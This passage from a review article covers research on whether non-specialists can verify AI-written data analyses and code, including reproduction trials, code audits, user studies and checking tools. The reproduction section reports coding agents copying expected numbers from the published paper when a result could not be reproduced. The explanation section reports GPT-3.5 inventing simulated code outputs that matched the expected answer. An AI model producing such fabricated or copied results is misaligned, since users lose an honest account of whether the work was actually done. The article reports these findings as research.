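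This is a harder test than the spreadsheet experiments, and perhaps too hard. The seven hours covered three tasks, and participants became co-authors of the paper regardless of how many errors they found. With only 12 studies, a few well-hidden errors could lower the average a lot. A paid auditor with a week might do much better. But few people who ask an assistant for a number will spend even an hour checking it.

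The teams also reported about 0.68 false errors per team, compared with 1.90 real ones. The number of false errors didn't clearly differ between the three ways of working, so the AI-led teams' problem was mostly that they missed real errors.

### What the AI-led teams can stand for

The AI-led teams were in some ways like a non-specialist, who can learn from the code only through an assistant. But most knew how to program, and could adjust file paths and run ChatGPT's scripts on their own computers. A non-specialist with the same assistant would probably have found no more than the AI-led teams' 0.23 major errors.

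But the assistant was the 2024 version of ChatGPT, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and could itself run only Python, while the studies used Stata and R. The 37% is out of date as an estimate of what AI can reproduce, and 0.23 may be equally out of date as an estimate of the errors it can help people find. The human-only results should stay current for much longer.

It is harder to say why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than human-only teams, since the AI-assisted teams could read everything and were free to ignore ChatGPT. They may have left some of the checking to ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams with an AI may have felt less responsible for the outcome, while good programmers in the human-only teams may have tried harder. Simple over-reliance does not fit the data very well, because the AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts also found fewer errors, though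 the groups were small and the difference was not significant.

AI-assisted teams found as many errors as human-only teams in the data preparation, where mistakes include bad merges and wrongly defined variables. There is weak evidence that they found fewer in the regressions, where the reader has to compare the code with what the article describes. Teams working in Stata also found significantly more major errors than teams working in R, but the two groups checked different studies, so the gap could reflect the errors in those studies as much as the teams themselves.

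### Why reproducing a number finds few errors

Almost all of the human-only teams reproduced the published results, on average in less than an hour and a half, but they missed most of the known errors. When people reproduce a result, they know what number to expect and can stop when they get it. They have no such signal when looking for errors, and finding none doesn't tell them whether the code is clean.

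Let $C$ be the code, $D$ the data, $r$ the published number and $M$ the method that the article describes. Reproducing the result tests whether

$$C(D) = r$$

To be free of implementation errors, the code has to do what the article says, so that

$$C(D) = M(D)$$

The published number came from the code, so the first equation usually holds even if the code contains mistakes. If the clinician's assistant reruns the faulty join from the earlier example, the mean change in blood pressure is 0 again, and the result counts as reproduced. The second equation can also hold when there are method errors, because $M$ itself may be unsuitable.

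Rerunning the code catches some errors. Brodeur and colleagues give the example of a coefficient that is 0.034 in the code's output but −0.034 in the article.

This limitation affects non-specialists more than programmers because rerunning an analysis is the only technical check both groups can do equally well. It is also the easiest check for non-specialists, since it takes a single request to a coding agent, but it leaves most implementation errors and nearly all method errors in place.

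### Agents as reproducers in 2026

Agents have become much better at reproducing findings since the *PNAS* trial. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) the data and code from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They removed identifying details and set 221 tasks, such as reporting a particular coefficient.

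Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. It fixed missing packages and broken file paths without help, so it always produced an answer. Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of the papers. It produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, and about a quarter of the answers it produced were wrong.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 37% for AI-led teams, because the papers were different and Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Still, an agent working alone now does most of what the AI-led teams struggled to do in seven hours.

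In the ten impossible tasks, which are more relevant to checking, the correct response was to report that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents did so every time when they had only the data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy over three runs of the ten tasks fell to 63.3% (19 of 30 responses correct) and Codex's fell to 90% (27 of 30). When the agents were wrong, they tended to take the expected number from the paper.

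A further test prompted the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex's score fell to 60% on the impossible tasks. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than with the paper and an ordinary prompt. Access to the paper was therefore enough to lower Claude Code's score, and the leading prompt did not lower it further.

Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early versions of their own system, where agents that could see the published results often copied them. A user who asks an agent to confirm that the average change was −5 also gives it the answer. Asking for the average change without mentioning −5 is a better check.

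In the final version, agents had only the data and a description of the methods. The best of them, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source tool OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the published ones.

Rebuilding an analysis in this way is closer to looking for errors than rerunning it is, because it compares $C(D)$ with an independent attempt at $M(D)$. When the two differ, either the new code is wrong, the original code is wrong, or the description is too vague to determine which is right. Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of the differences to papers that left out or contradicted what their code did. One paper left out how its data recorded party affiliation. Democrats were recorded as 200, but Claude Code assumed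 the value was 100.

A mismatch is therefore a reason to check for an error, but doesn't prove there is one. There would be many to check, because when the same agent repeated the same paper, about half of its coefficients differed from its earlier estimates by more than the original margin of error. A domain expert could often resolve a case like the party codes by checking the survey's codebook, without reading a script, if someone first narrowed the disagreement to that one choice.

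In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), an agent has to reproduce the results of 112 social science papers and judge whether each paper is consistent with its code and data. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best score in 2025 was 36.6%. By 2026, agents were much stronger and had scored highly on reproduction, but those scores alone do not show how many errors a current agent would find.

### Errors in published code

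Journals in economics and political science increasingly require authors to share their data and code, so anyone can now inspect a large body of analysis code. In *Nature* in 2026, Singh and colleagues reported an audit of 110 articles from leading journals in the two fields. They found that 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, but 26 contained substantive coding errors.

Of the 26 articles with substantively wrong code, at least nine or ten had code that ran and returned the published numbers, because only about 16 or 17 articles were not fully reproducible. The actual number is probably higher.

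The errors included duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables and models that differed from the ones the articles described. Professional researchers had therefore made the same kind of error as the one in the clinician's join, which also involved duplicate observations. A wrongly coded treatment variable might count people who received a programme as people who did not. A domain expert could catch that by comparing the number of treated people in the data with the number known to have taken part, but would have no reason to suspect it from a regression table.

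These errors were published even though the code was open. Nobody knows how many earlier readers had opened the files, let alone read them, so the audit can't measure how good those readers were at finding errors. Reviewers spend much of their effort getting code to run at all. Singh and colleagues report that only one in five of the data and code packages their World Bank team checks reproduces as submitted. At the American Economic Association, the reviewers of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts recommended only 31 for acceptance without changes to the package.

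The audit gives a rough idea of how often skilled people's code is wrong, which is the fair comparison for anyone who used to get their numbers from an analyst. Auditors found substantive errors in 26 of 110 articles, or about 24%. Each article has many results, so the error rate for a single number must be much lower, and a substantive error need not overturn an article's conclusion. But 26 is probably an undercount, because auditors miss errors too. If they caught two thirds of the flawed articles, the true number would be 39. The teams in the *PNAS* trial caught a far smaller share of individual errors.

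## Experiments with people who do not program

Everyone in the spreadsheet and code experiments could read the formulas or scripts they were checking. Virk and Liu tested people who knew the subject but could not program. Most of the flaws in the material they used were unsuitable methods or omissions, which domain knowledge ought to help people find.

### Eight analyses of television sales

Virk and Liu recruited ten people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development, had at least an undergraduate degree, and used marketing data to make decisions at least once a month. None had professional experience in programming or data science.

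Each participant read eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a hypothetical television company. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, had produced the analyses, and each contained at least one flaw that Virk and Liu had already identified. They call a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead someone to make a poor decision.

| Task for the AI | A flaw in its answer | Knowledge that could reveal it | Safety-critical |
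| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add variables that help predict sales | No variables for the delayed effect of marketing | Technical and domain | No |
| Choose the best model for predicting sales | Gives an error measure that is hard to interpret | Technical, or just critical thinking | Yes |
| Set the drivers of sales to maximise sales | Also "optimises" competitors' online advertising | Domain | Yes |
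| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical, or just critical thinking | Yes |
| Explain why similar marketing gives different sales | Mentions outside factors but names none, such as holidays | Technical and domain | No |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares sales only with factors from the same week | Technical | Yes |
| Explain sudden sales peaks | Leaves out holidays | Domain | No |
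| Estimate the effect of more promotions or discounts | Ignores diminishing returns | Technical and domain | Yes |

Virk and Liu gave participants several reasons to look for errors. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay. People who use ChatGPT at work get much less encouragement to look for errors.

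Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one participant, and some of the safety-critical ones were found by nobody. In the first task, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added. But with only ten participants, the true detection rate for a flaw that nobody found could be as high as about 26%.

One of the flaws that nobody found is debatable. When the AI looked for the settings that would maximise sales, it kept each driver, such as advertising spending, within the range observed over the 27 weeks. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. But a statistician might well defend the AI's choice, since a model is unreliable outside the range of its data and the task called for "reasonable ranges".

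Participants could recognise some technical problems. Virk and Liu report that participants identified 79 flaws, of which 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required neither kind of expertise. A flaw can be in more than one group. The percentages fit a total of 54 better than 79, so they are best treated as approximate. The shares also depend on how many flaws of each type there were to find, so they do not show that marketers are better at finding technical flaws than marketing ones.

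### A single price and a missing holiday

In the pricing task, testing a single price could miss most of the available gain in sales. In a made-up example, the company sells 480 televisions in an average week, and the model predicts sales of 500 at $1,000 and 560 at $850. If the AI tested only $1,000, it would report a gain of 20 televisions a week when a gain of at least 80 was available.

Five of the ten participants noticed this. Catching it takes no statistics or marketing experience, because a reader only has to compare the range in the question with the single price in the answer.

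The holiday task was different because the AI's answer could overlook holidays without containing a false statement. To notice the omission, participants had to think of holidays unprompted, and most did not. In general, participants flagged explicit faults more often than missing elements, as spreadsheet inspectors do.

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions when they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because no alternative came to mind. To test both explanations, they recruited another 18 people using the same criteria and had the AI produce new analyses. Every participant read four analyses divided into steps with headings, and four that also listed two alternatives to each step. Nine people judged each version of each task.

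In the pricing task, eight of nine participants noticed the flaw when they saw only the steps, but four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives. The alternatives may have distracted them, since many were technical, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the alternatives made no difference. Comparing the eight of nine with the five of ten in the first survey is even less certain, because both the AI's answer and the layout had changed.

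The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, including the one about holidays. On these tasks, participants who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. The flaws they found were not directly related to the alternatives, so the lists may simply have prompted people to think harder. In the table above, all four tasks have a flaw that domain knowledge could reveal. This could be a coincidence, but is worth testing with more people.

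### Why people missed what they knew

Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply domain knowledge and critical thinking in an unfamiliar technical setting. A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain this, because many of the flaws could be spotted without any. They also rule out overconfidence, since they had warned the participants, asked them to look for mistakes and paid them for good performance.

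The comments partly support this account. Participants often discussed a method in general terms without examining its steps. One marketing associate called comparing two models "a productive idea" and found no obvious deficiency. Others wanted charts and concrete figures, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results." The AI had reported the better model's mean squared error, the average of its squared prediction errors, as about 133,936,095. To judge the model, a reader would have to take the square root, about 11,573, and compare it with typical weekly sales.

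But the surveys don't test the explanation directly. A simple test would be to ask some marketers why television sales peak, without showing them an analysis, and ask others to criticise the AI's answer. If many in the first group mentioned holidays and few in the second did, the technical setting would be a likely cause. Data scientists might miss the holidays too, which would suggest a more general difficulty with noticing omissions, but Virk and Liu had no expert group for comparison. How well participants judged the alternatives had no apparent relation to their professional experience or the time they spent on each task.

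*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-coders, novices and professional developers who build software by prompting an AI. It found that all three groups recognised the risks of AI-generated code, but their ability to check it depended on experience. This is consistent with the finding that warnings are not enough.

Some of the participants' criticisms were wrong. One real estate manager thought the AI should use more data to test a model than to train it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't report how often participants made wrong criticisms, and they couldn't have measured how often people reject a correct analysis, because every analysis had a flaw. The five complaints out of ten in the pricing task therefore don't show that readers can tell good analyses from bad ones.

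The study is limited as evidence about showing code mainly because participants never saw any, and Virk and Liu deliberately left out implementation errors. Seeing the code might have helped in the pricing task, where readers could have spotted a lone `1000`, but probably not with the holidays. To learn what non-specialists do with code, we have to look at studies of programming students.

### Beginners who read what the code should do

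*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory data science course in Python and no further computing courses. They were beginners, but most non-specialists know even less Python.

For each of five tasks, a student read a description of a short function and predicted its output for three inputs. The student then read code from Code Llama, an older model, and predicted the code's output for the same inputs. Half of the code was faulty, and the researchers reminded students that it might contain bugs. To pass each part, a student had to predict all three outputs correctly.

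Students understood 59% of the descriptions but got only 32.5% of the code right. Even when they understood the description, they got the code right only 42% of the time.

In one task, the function had to reverse each word in a list and then sort the results. Given "cat", "dog" and "bee", it should return "eeb", "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "bee", "dog" and "cat". A student who read the description and only skimmed the code would probably expect the faulty version to return the correct output.

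Students often seem to have assumed that the code did what its description said. They did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code, and 29 of the 32 at least once gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said they had made this assumption. Zi and colleagues attribute the pattern to automation bias, a tendency to assume that a machine's output is right.

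The better scores on correct code are therefore weak evidence that students understood it. A student who ignored the code and answered from the description would get full marks whenever the description was clear and the code was correct, but would fail on faulty code, the kind an auditor needs to understand.

Unfamiliar Python was also a common problem. Eighteen students came across features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. AI models tend to write the compact Python that professionals prefer, while introductory courses teach longer forms. Comments in the code had no clear effect on success.

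Predicting an exact output is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so the 32.5% figure doesn't measure how often students noticed errors. Half of the students (16) described cases where they thought the code was wrong but could not work out what it would return. Ten of them could say exactly where the code and the description disagreed. Some beginners can therefore usefully question code without fully understanding it, though Zi and colleagues did not count how often students doubted correct code.

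### Replacing the code with an explanation

Beginners who see code often ask for an explanation of it. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) gave ten students an ordinary chat with GPT-3.5, which showed them its code. When these students tried to understand the code, they asked for a complete explanation in more than 85% of cases. Half of the students said in interviews that the explanations were too long or complex.

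Another ten students used IntelliExplain, a system built on the same model that gave them a short plain-language explanation so they did not have to read the code. Of the 20 students, 18 had no experience with databases and 19 had taken an introductory Python course. Each student had ten tasks in Python and ten in SQL, a language for querying databases. Yan and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong and gave the students five minutes per task to get the model to correct its code.

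| | Ordinary chat with code | IntelliExplain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL tasks solved | 10% | 22% |
| Python tasks solved | 26% | 52% |
| Accurate corrections, SQL | 38% | 53% |
| Accurate corrections, Python | 42% | 64% |
| Average time per SQL task | 148 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average time per Python task | 181 seconds | 153 seconds |

The students with explanations did better and worked faster, but the explanations may not be the only reason. IntelliExplain also ran the code and showed the results. In the Python tasks, which came with expected outputs, seven of its ten users looked at the results first and read the explanation when something didn't match. Students in the ordinary chat sometimes asked GPT-3.5 to simulate running the code, and it sometimes invented a result that matched the expected one.

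Yan and colleagues also ran the two groups as separate studies and do not describe random assignment. Their p-value for the SQL improvement, 0.042, must come from a one-sided test. The improvement would fall just short of significance with the more usual two-sided test.

The explanations could describe the code faithfully and still not reveal the error, a weakness that also matters for Virk and Liu's results. In one case where the explanation did reveal the error, the question was about left-handed winners of matches at a tennis championship. The model had added the condition `loser_hand != 'L'`, which excluded matches against left-handed opponents. The explanation mentioned this condition, so a reader could catch the mistake by comparing the English explanation with the question.

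Explanations of code can also leave out its errors. Yan and colleagues examined explanations of 30 incorrect SQL queries and 30 incorrect Python programs. All but one of the explanations were faithful to the code, but the error was visible in only 52% of the faithful SQL explanations and 67% of the faithful Python ones. Readers can't reliably find an error that a short explanation leaves out. A longer explanation would include more of the errors, but the students in the ordinary chat found long explanations hard to follow.

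GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current model would presumably solve most of these tasks without help. But novices still have trouble with current tools. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), which studied 20 visualisation novices in 60 ChatGPT sessions, found flawed charts, limited checking and failed attempts to fix errors.

### Repairing database queries

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), 26 participants repaired incorrect SQL queries that AI models had written. Nine were novices who had never used SQL or did not know its syntax, ten had basic knowledge and seven were experienced. They edited some queries directly and repaired others using a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a chatbot. Each person had 45 minutes and completed 22 queries on average.

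Participants repaired 55% of the queries by direct editing, 56% with the explanations, 60% with the diagrams and 53% with the chatbot. These differences were not significant. Participants repaired about 73% of easy queries but 30% of hard ones.

Ning and colleagues do not report accuracy by skill, so the 55% is weak evidence about novices. They also counted queries as direct edits when participants ignored an aid, which could have hidden a benefit of the aids. Experienced users ignored the explanations and diagrams about half of the time, while novices used them for almost 90% of the queries that offered them. The direct-editing group therefore included extra queries from experienced users, which probably raised its success rate. The researchers also removed skipped queries, less than 10% of the data, and these may have been the ones participants found hardest.

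Every query was wrong, so this experiment also could not measure how often participants would flag a correct query as wrong. Participants could treat the first suspicious part of a query as a likely error, which would be a poor strategy when most queries are correct.

Even people who know SQL may make more mistakes when they start from an AI-written query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), people who knew SQL answered 46% of questions correctly when they started from an AI-generated query they could edit, compared with 64% when they wrote their own. With only 20 participants, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The group with AI worked faster, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

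### Random assignment to code or no code

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recruited only non-programmers and randomly assigned them to see or not see analysis code. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, but they recruited people with jobs related to data analysis, whether or not they could program.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated ten statements about visits to an online shop, such as the share of visitors who came from email, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements. Another also saw four pieces of commented Python code and the output of each. The last group saw "citations", panels that showed the steps and results behind each statement without code.

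In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct, so the higher average rating with code (2.44, compared with 0.93 without support) could reflect either checking or misplaced trust. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong.

| Average rating | Statements only | With code and output | With citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
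| Four wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Correct minus wrong | −0.52 | 2.37 | 4.96 |

Participants who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones as more accurate than the correct ones. Those who also saw the code and its output rated correct statements higher and wrong statements lower than the first group did, and both differences were significant. If the code had merely looked convincing, ratings of the wrong statements should have risen too. This is direct evidence that seeing code together with its output can help people judge more accurately whether a result is correct.

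The average of 0.03 is still almost exactly neutral, so participants who saw the code did not, on the whole, reject the wrong statements. The much lower rating with citations can't be fairly compared with this one, because the citation panels marked the errors in red, while participants with code had to find the errors themselves.

Participants could find the errors in two of the wrong statements without reading any code, because the code was right but the summary did not match its output. For example, the output showed that the United States had 1,844 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the statement put the figure at over 2,000. In the other two, the code left out a filter. One statement gave email's share of traffic among people aged 45 to 70, but the code had calculated it for all ages. To trace that error, a reader had to notice that no line of code selected the age group.

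Law and colleagues do not report the two types separately, so the improvement might come entirely from the printed output. If participants with code had still rated the missing-filter statements at 1.63, an average of −1.57 for the other two would produce the overall average of 0.03.

The researchers also do not report results by programming skill. In the code group of the second experiment, 5 people had no coding experience, 11 were beginners and 14 had more experience. Because the researchers recorded each person's experience, they could check whether the 16 people who were beginners or had never coded also rated correct statements above wrong ones, and whether this held when the only evidence of the error was a missing line of code.

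## Experiments with editable steps, intermediate tables and examples

Law and colleagues could not separate the benefit of seeing code from the benefit of seeing its output. If most of the benefit came from the output, non-specialists may not need the code, only a better view of what it does to the data. Some research tools therefore show intermediate tables, which contain the data after each step of an analysis. Others describe each step in English and let the user rewrite the description, or have the user pick the right answer for a tiny made-up dataset.

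### Helper columns and sample rows

*ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) tested an Excel add-in for people who ask for a new column in plain English. Codex, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, wrote Python to fill the column. Users saw a description of the calculation instead of the code. They could split the calculation into helper columns, each holding the result of one part. They could also open a short table of "summary rows", which showed one example from each group of rows that the calculation handled in the same way.

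Suppose a user who doesn't know Python asks for people's initials, and two of the eleven people in the table have no middle name. The code returns a blank for those two, but the first few rows look fine. The summary rows show one of the blanks next to one of the nine normal results. The user can then see from the helper columns that the last initial is correct and that the blank comes from joining the first and middle initials.

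In the experiment, 24 spreadsheet users had seven minutes to judge each of four generated columns. They had descriptions and summary rows for all four, but helper columns for only two. The two simpler programs were correct, and the two more complex ones were wrong in a few rows.

Participants judged the correct programs accurately in 43 of 48 cases, so the false alarm rate was at most about 10%. For the faulty programs, they were right in 20 of 48 cases, were wrong in 12 and ran out of time in 16. The detection rate was therefore 42%, or 63% of the cases finished in time, which is close to the rates in the old spreadsheet experiments. Of the 24 participants, 18 were at least moderately experienced programmers.

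Helper columns did not measurably improve accuracy. In one faulty task, about which television shows were popular, 2 of 12 people with helper columns got the answer right, compared with 7 of 12 without them. The difference was not significant, but the people with helper columns were significantly less confident. The fault was in the last branch of a chain of conditions, and users had to split the calculation four times to reach it. On the other faulty task, the two groups did about equally well. Participants still rated the values in the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

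Those who finished took 3.4 to 4.7 minutes on average, depending on the task. Ferdowsi and colleagues did not compare times with and without helper columns, because participants were talking as they worked. Participants used ColDeco for every task, so the experiment can't show how much the descriptions and summary rows helped.

### Explanations that users can edit

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct a database query by editing an English explanation of it. The system uses fixed rules to translate each clause of the query into an English step. Users can point at a column name in the explanation to highlight that column in the database, or click a step to see the intermediate table it produces. If a step is wrong, they rewrite it in English and a model changes the matching part of the query.

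For example, a user asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. One step in the explanation is "Keep the records where month is January", and no step mentions the year. The user changes January to "between January and March" and adds a step for 2022. The user can notice the omission of the year by comparing the short list of steps with the question.

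Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid and two other tools, MISP and DIY. MISP users answer multiple-choice questions about the query, while DIY users see the query's steps explained and can swap terms using drop-down menus. All three tools used the same model to write queries, and the model's first query was correct about half of the time. Students had ten minutes with each tool for eight tasks.

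| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of completed tasks that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Correct tasks, students who had never used SQL | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct tasks, students fluent in SQL | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Confidence in the final query, out of 7 | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.42 |

Students who had never used SQL did nearly as well with SQLucid as the five who were fluent in it. This is some of the best evidence that people can correct a query they can't read. They also seem to have left SQLucid's first query alone in the tasks where it was right. But 15% of the queries they accepted were wrong, even though their average confidence was 6.42 out of 7.

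Tian and colleagues used weak tools for comparison. Ning and colleagues had already tested both, an explanation tool and a chatbot, and neither did better than editing the SQL directly. Tian and colleagues did not test an ordinary chat that shows the query and its result.

A smaller experiment with eight people tested SQLucid with some features removed. Accuracy was 81.6% with only the editable explanation and 84.3% with highlighting and intermediate tables as well. The extra features helped people complete more tasks (6.4 instead of 4.9) and made them significantly more confident, but most of the accuracy seems to have come from the editable explanation.

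An explanation that accurately describes a query can look right even when the query is wrong. One of the researchers worked through 100 tasks with SQLucid and got 89 right. In one failure, the query searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". A reader who only checked the explanation against the question would probably have approved the query.

### Choosing the right output for a small input

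Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, asked people neither to read the query nor to read an explanation of it. Their method, APEL, works as follows:

1. Codex writes many candidate queries for a question. APEL merges those that behave identically and keeps the 16 most common. The more often Codex produced a candidate, the higher its starting probability.
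2. APEL generates random databases, looks for one on which the candidates give usefully different answers, and deletes rows to make it small.
3. A person sees the question, the small database and up to six possible outputs, and picks the right output or "none of the above".
4. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that give the chosen output and lowers the others.
5. It repeats this with a new database, asking each person at most three times, and stops early if one candidate's probability exceeds 0.9.

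In one example, the task was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty candidate query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and kept the names on both lists. This mistake is hard to see even for someone who knows SQL. APEL can show a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice" and the correct one returns nothing, so anyone who understands the question can choose between the outputs.

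People make mistakes, so APEL does not discard a candidate after one answer. If $s$ is a candidate query and $r$ is the person's response, the updated probability is

$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(s)\,p(r \mid s)$$

Suppose the faulty query starts at 0.7 and the correct one at 0.3. Assume also that people know the right output 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random among three options. They then choose the right output with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. After one answer in favour of the correct query, its probability is

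$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

A second answer in its favour, on a different database, raises it to about 0.96.

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not computer science students or graduates. After a 12-minute tutorial, they worked on 240 questions. An average of 2.5 people answered each question, and each database had about eight rows of data. Individual answers were right 72% of the time. But the queries APEL selected from the combined answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for Codex's most common candidate.

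Database experts had originally written queries for the same 240 questions, and these were also right 75% of the time. This match should be discounted somewhat, because the experts had no candidates to choose from and the dataset favoured short, plausible queries. Two of the researchers also used APEL to decide which queries were correct, which may have biased the result slightly in its favour. Still, the small databases exposed mistakes by the experts. For example, when a question asked how many concerts each singer had given, the experts' query used an inner join, which dropped every singer who had given none.

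The clinician could catch the faulty join in the same way. If one candidate program averages over patients and another over visits, they will give different results on a table where one patient visits often, and the clinician can work out the right average by hand.

However, APEL can only select a correct query if one is on the list, and for 12% of the questions, none of the 16 candidates was right. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, as Claude did with the boundary in the eye study, all the candidates will contain the same mistake and no small database will expose it. People also need to be able to work out the answer themselves. Some of the students struggled with sums such as 170,115 plus 50,456, and nobody can check a regression coefficient this way without software.

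The work is also slow, and some students said it was boring. A set of 30 questions took one person one to two hours. With 2.5 people per question, that is five to ten minutes of human time for each question. The paper has no figures for how confident the students were.

### Editable assumptions in a longer analysis

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tested two interfaces built on GPT-4 Turbo for multi-step analyses, which are longer than a single query or spreadsheet column.

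The stepwise interface breaks the analysis into small goals. For each goal, the user sees the AI's assumptions and planned actions, edits them if necessary, and then sees the code and its output before moving on. In the phasewise interface, the user works on the whole analysis at once, editing assumptions about each relevant column, then a plan in English, then the code. In both, users can inspect intermediate tables and ask side questions about the data without disturbing the main analysis. The comparison was an ordinary chat that showed the assumptions, code and intermediate tables, but let users change them only by sending another message.

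Eighteen people did two tasks with each interface. Every task had two problems that the AI always got wrong without help. In one task, the AI had to find the best-paid remote jobs at US companies, but it did not clean up the country codes or use the column that recorded remote work.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hints needed after declaring a task finished | 13 | 10 | 8 |
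| Average time per task | 9.1 minutes | 11.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when at least one problem remained. They needed fewer hints with the new interfaces, but neither that difference nor the difference in time was significant. They did feel significantly more in control with both new interfaces and found verification significantly easier. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that actual control still has to be measured.

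All 18 participants regularly wrote Python, and they relied heavily on reading the code. One said you have to know how to code to check the result. The experiment therefore can't show that editable assumptions are enough for people who can't code. The non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study, who were given separate steps and sometimes alternatives to consider, improved on some tasks but not others.

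Some of the useful checks did not depend on code, though. In a task about Korean dramas, the AI had treated "Unknown" as a genre. One participant spotted this in the phasewise interface's table of genre values and corrected the assumption straight away, which a non-specialist could also have done.

### What editing adds and what it risks

Editing also lets a user test how much a result depends on a particular choice. Leaving out the clinician's one patient who got worse changes the mean from −5 to −10, and leaving out any one of the other patients changes it to about −3.3. Asking for a different exclusion can show the clinician that the size of the effect depends on who is in the sample.

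A test like this can occasionally expose an error. With the faulty join, the mean is 0, and it falls to −10 without the patient who got worse. Removing one of four patients would lower the mean that much only if that patient's change were +30, but it was +10. More often, an edit shows only whether a result is sensitive or stable. A wrong result can be stable if the mistake affects every version equally.

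Edits can also introduce errors. Teo and Tan saw this when people changed spreadsheet inputs, and an AI may also misinterpret the edit. The model behind SQLucid turned an edited step into exactly the expected clause 90.6% of the time, though some of the clauses that didn't match may have been equivalent. If errors were independent, two edits would both match about 82% of the time. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' interfaces, the AI sometimes ignored an edited assumption, and changing an early step erased edits to later ones. A user who does not reread the steps after an edit could easily miss either problem.

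A user may also keep editing until the result looks right. If there is no real effect and each version of an analysis has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent versions does so is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If someone tests ten independent versions of an analysis when there is no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 40%. The chance would be lower for versions that share the same data, because they are not independent, but choosing the best-looking one still makes its significance test misleading. The 1,058 regressions that Claude Code estimated on immigration and social policy included significant effects in both directions, so a user who preferred either result could have found support for it.

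Tian and colleagues measured repair, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues recorded how people edited and how much control they felt. None of the experiments in this section asked people to test how sensitive a result was, or measured how often people kept editing until they got the answer they wanted. The researchers set the criteria for success, and participants had no stake in the findings. Tools that save every version could at least let a colleague see how many a user tried.

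### Tools built on 2026 agents

Checking is still a problem with better models, and researchers have built new interfaces around them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested Pista, an Excel agent that runs on Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 16 people. Pista pauses after each important change, explains it and displays the formula. If a user edits a step, Pista redoes the later steps in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

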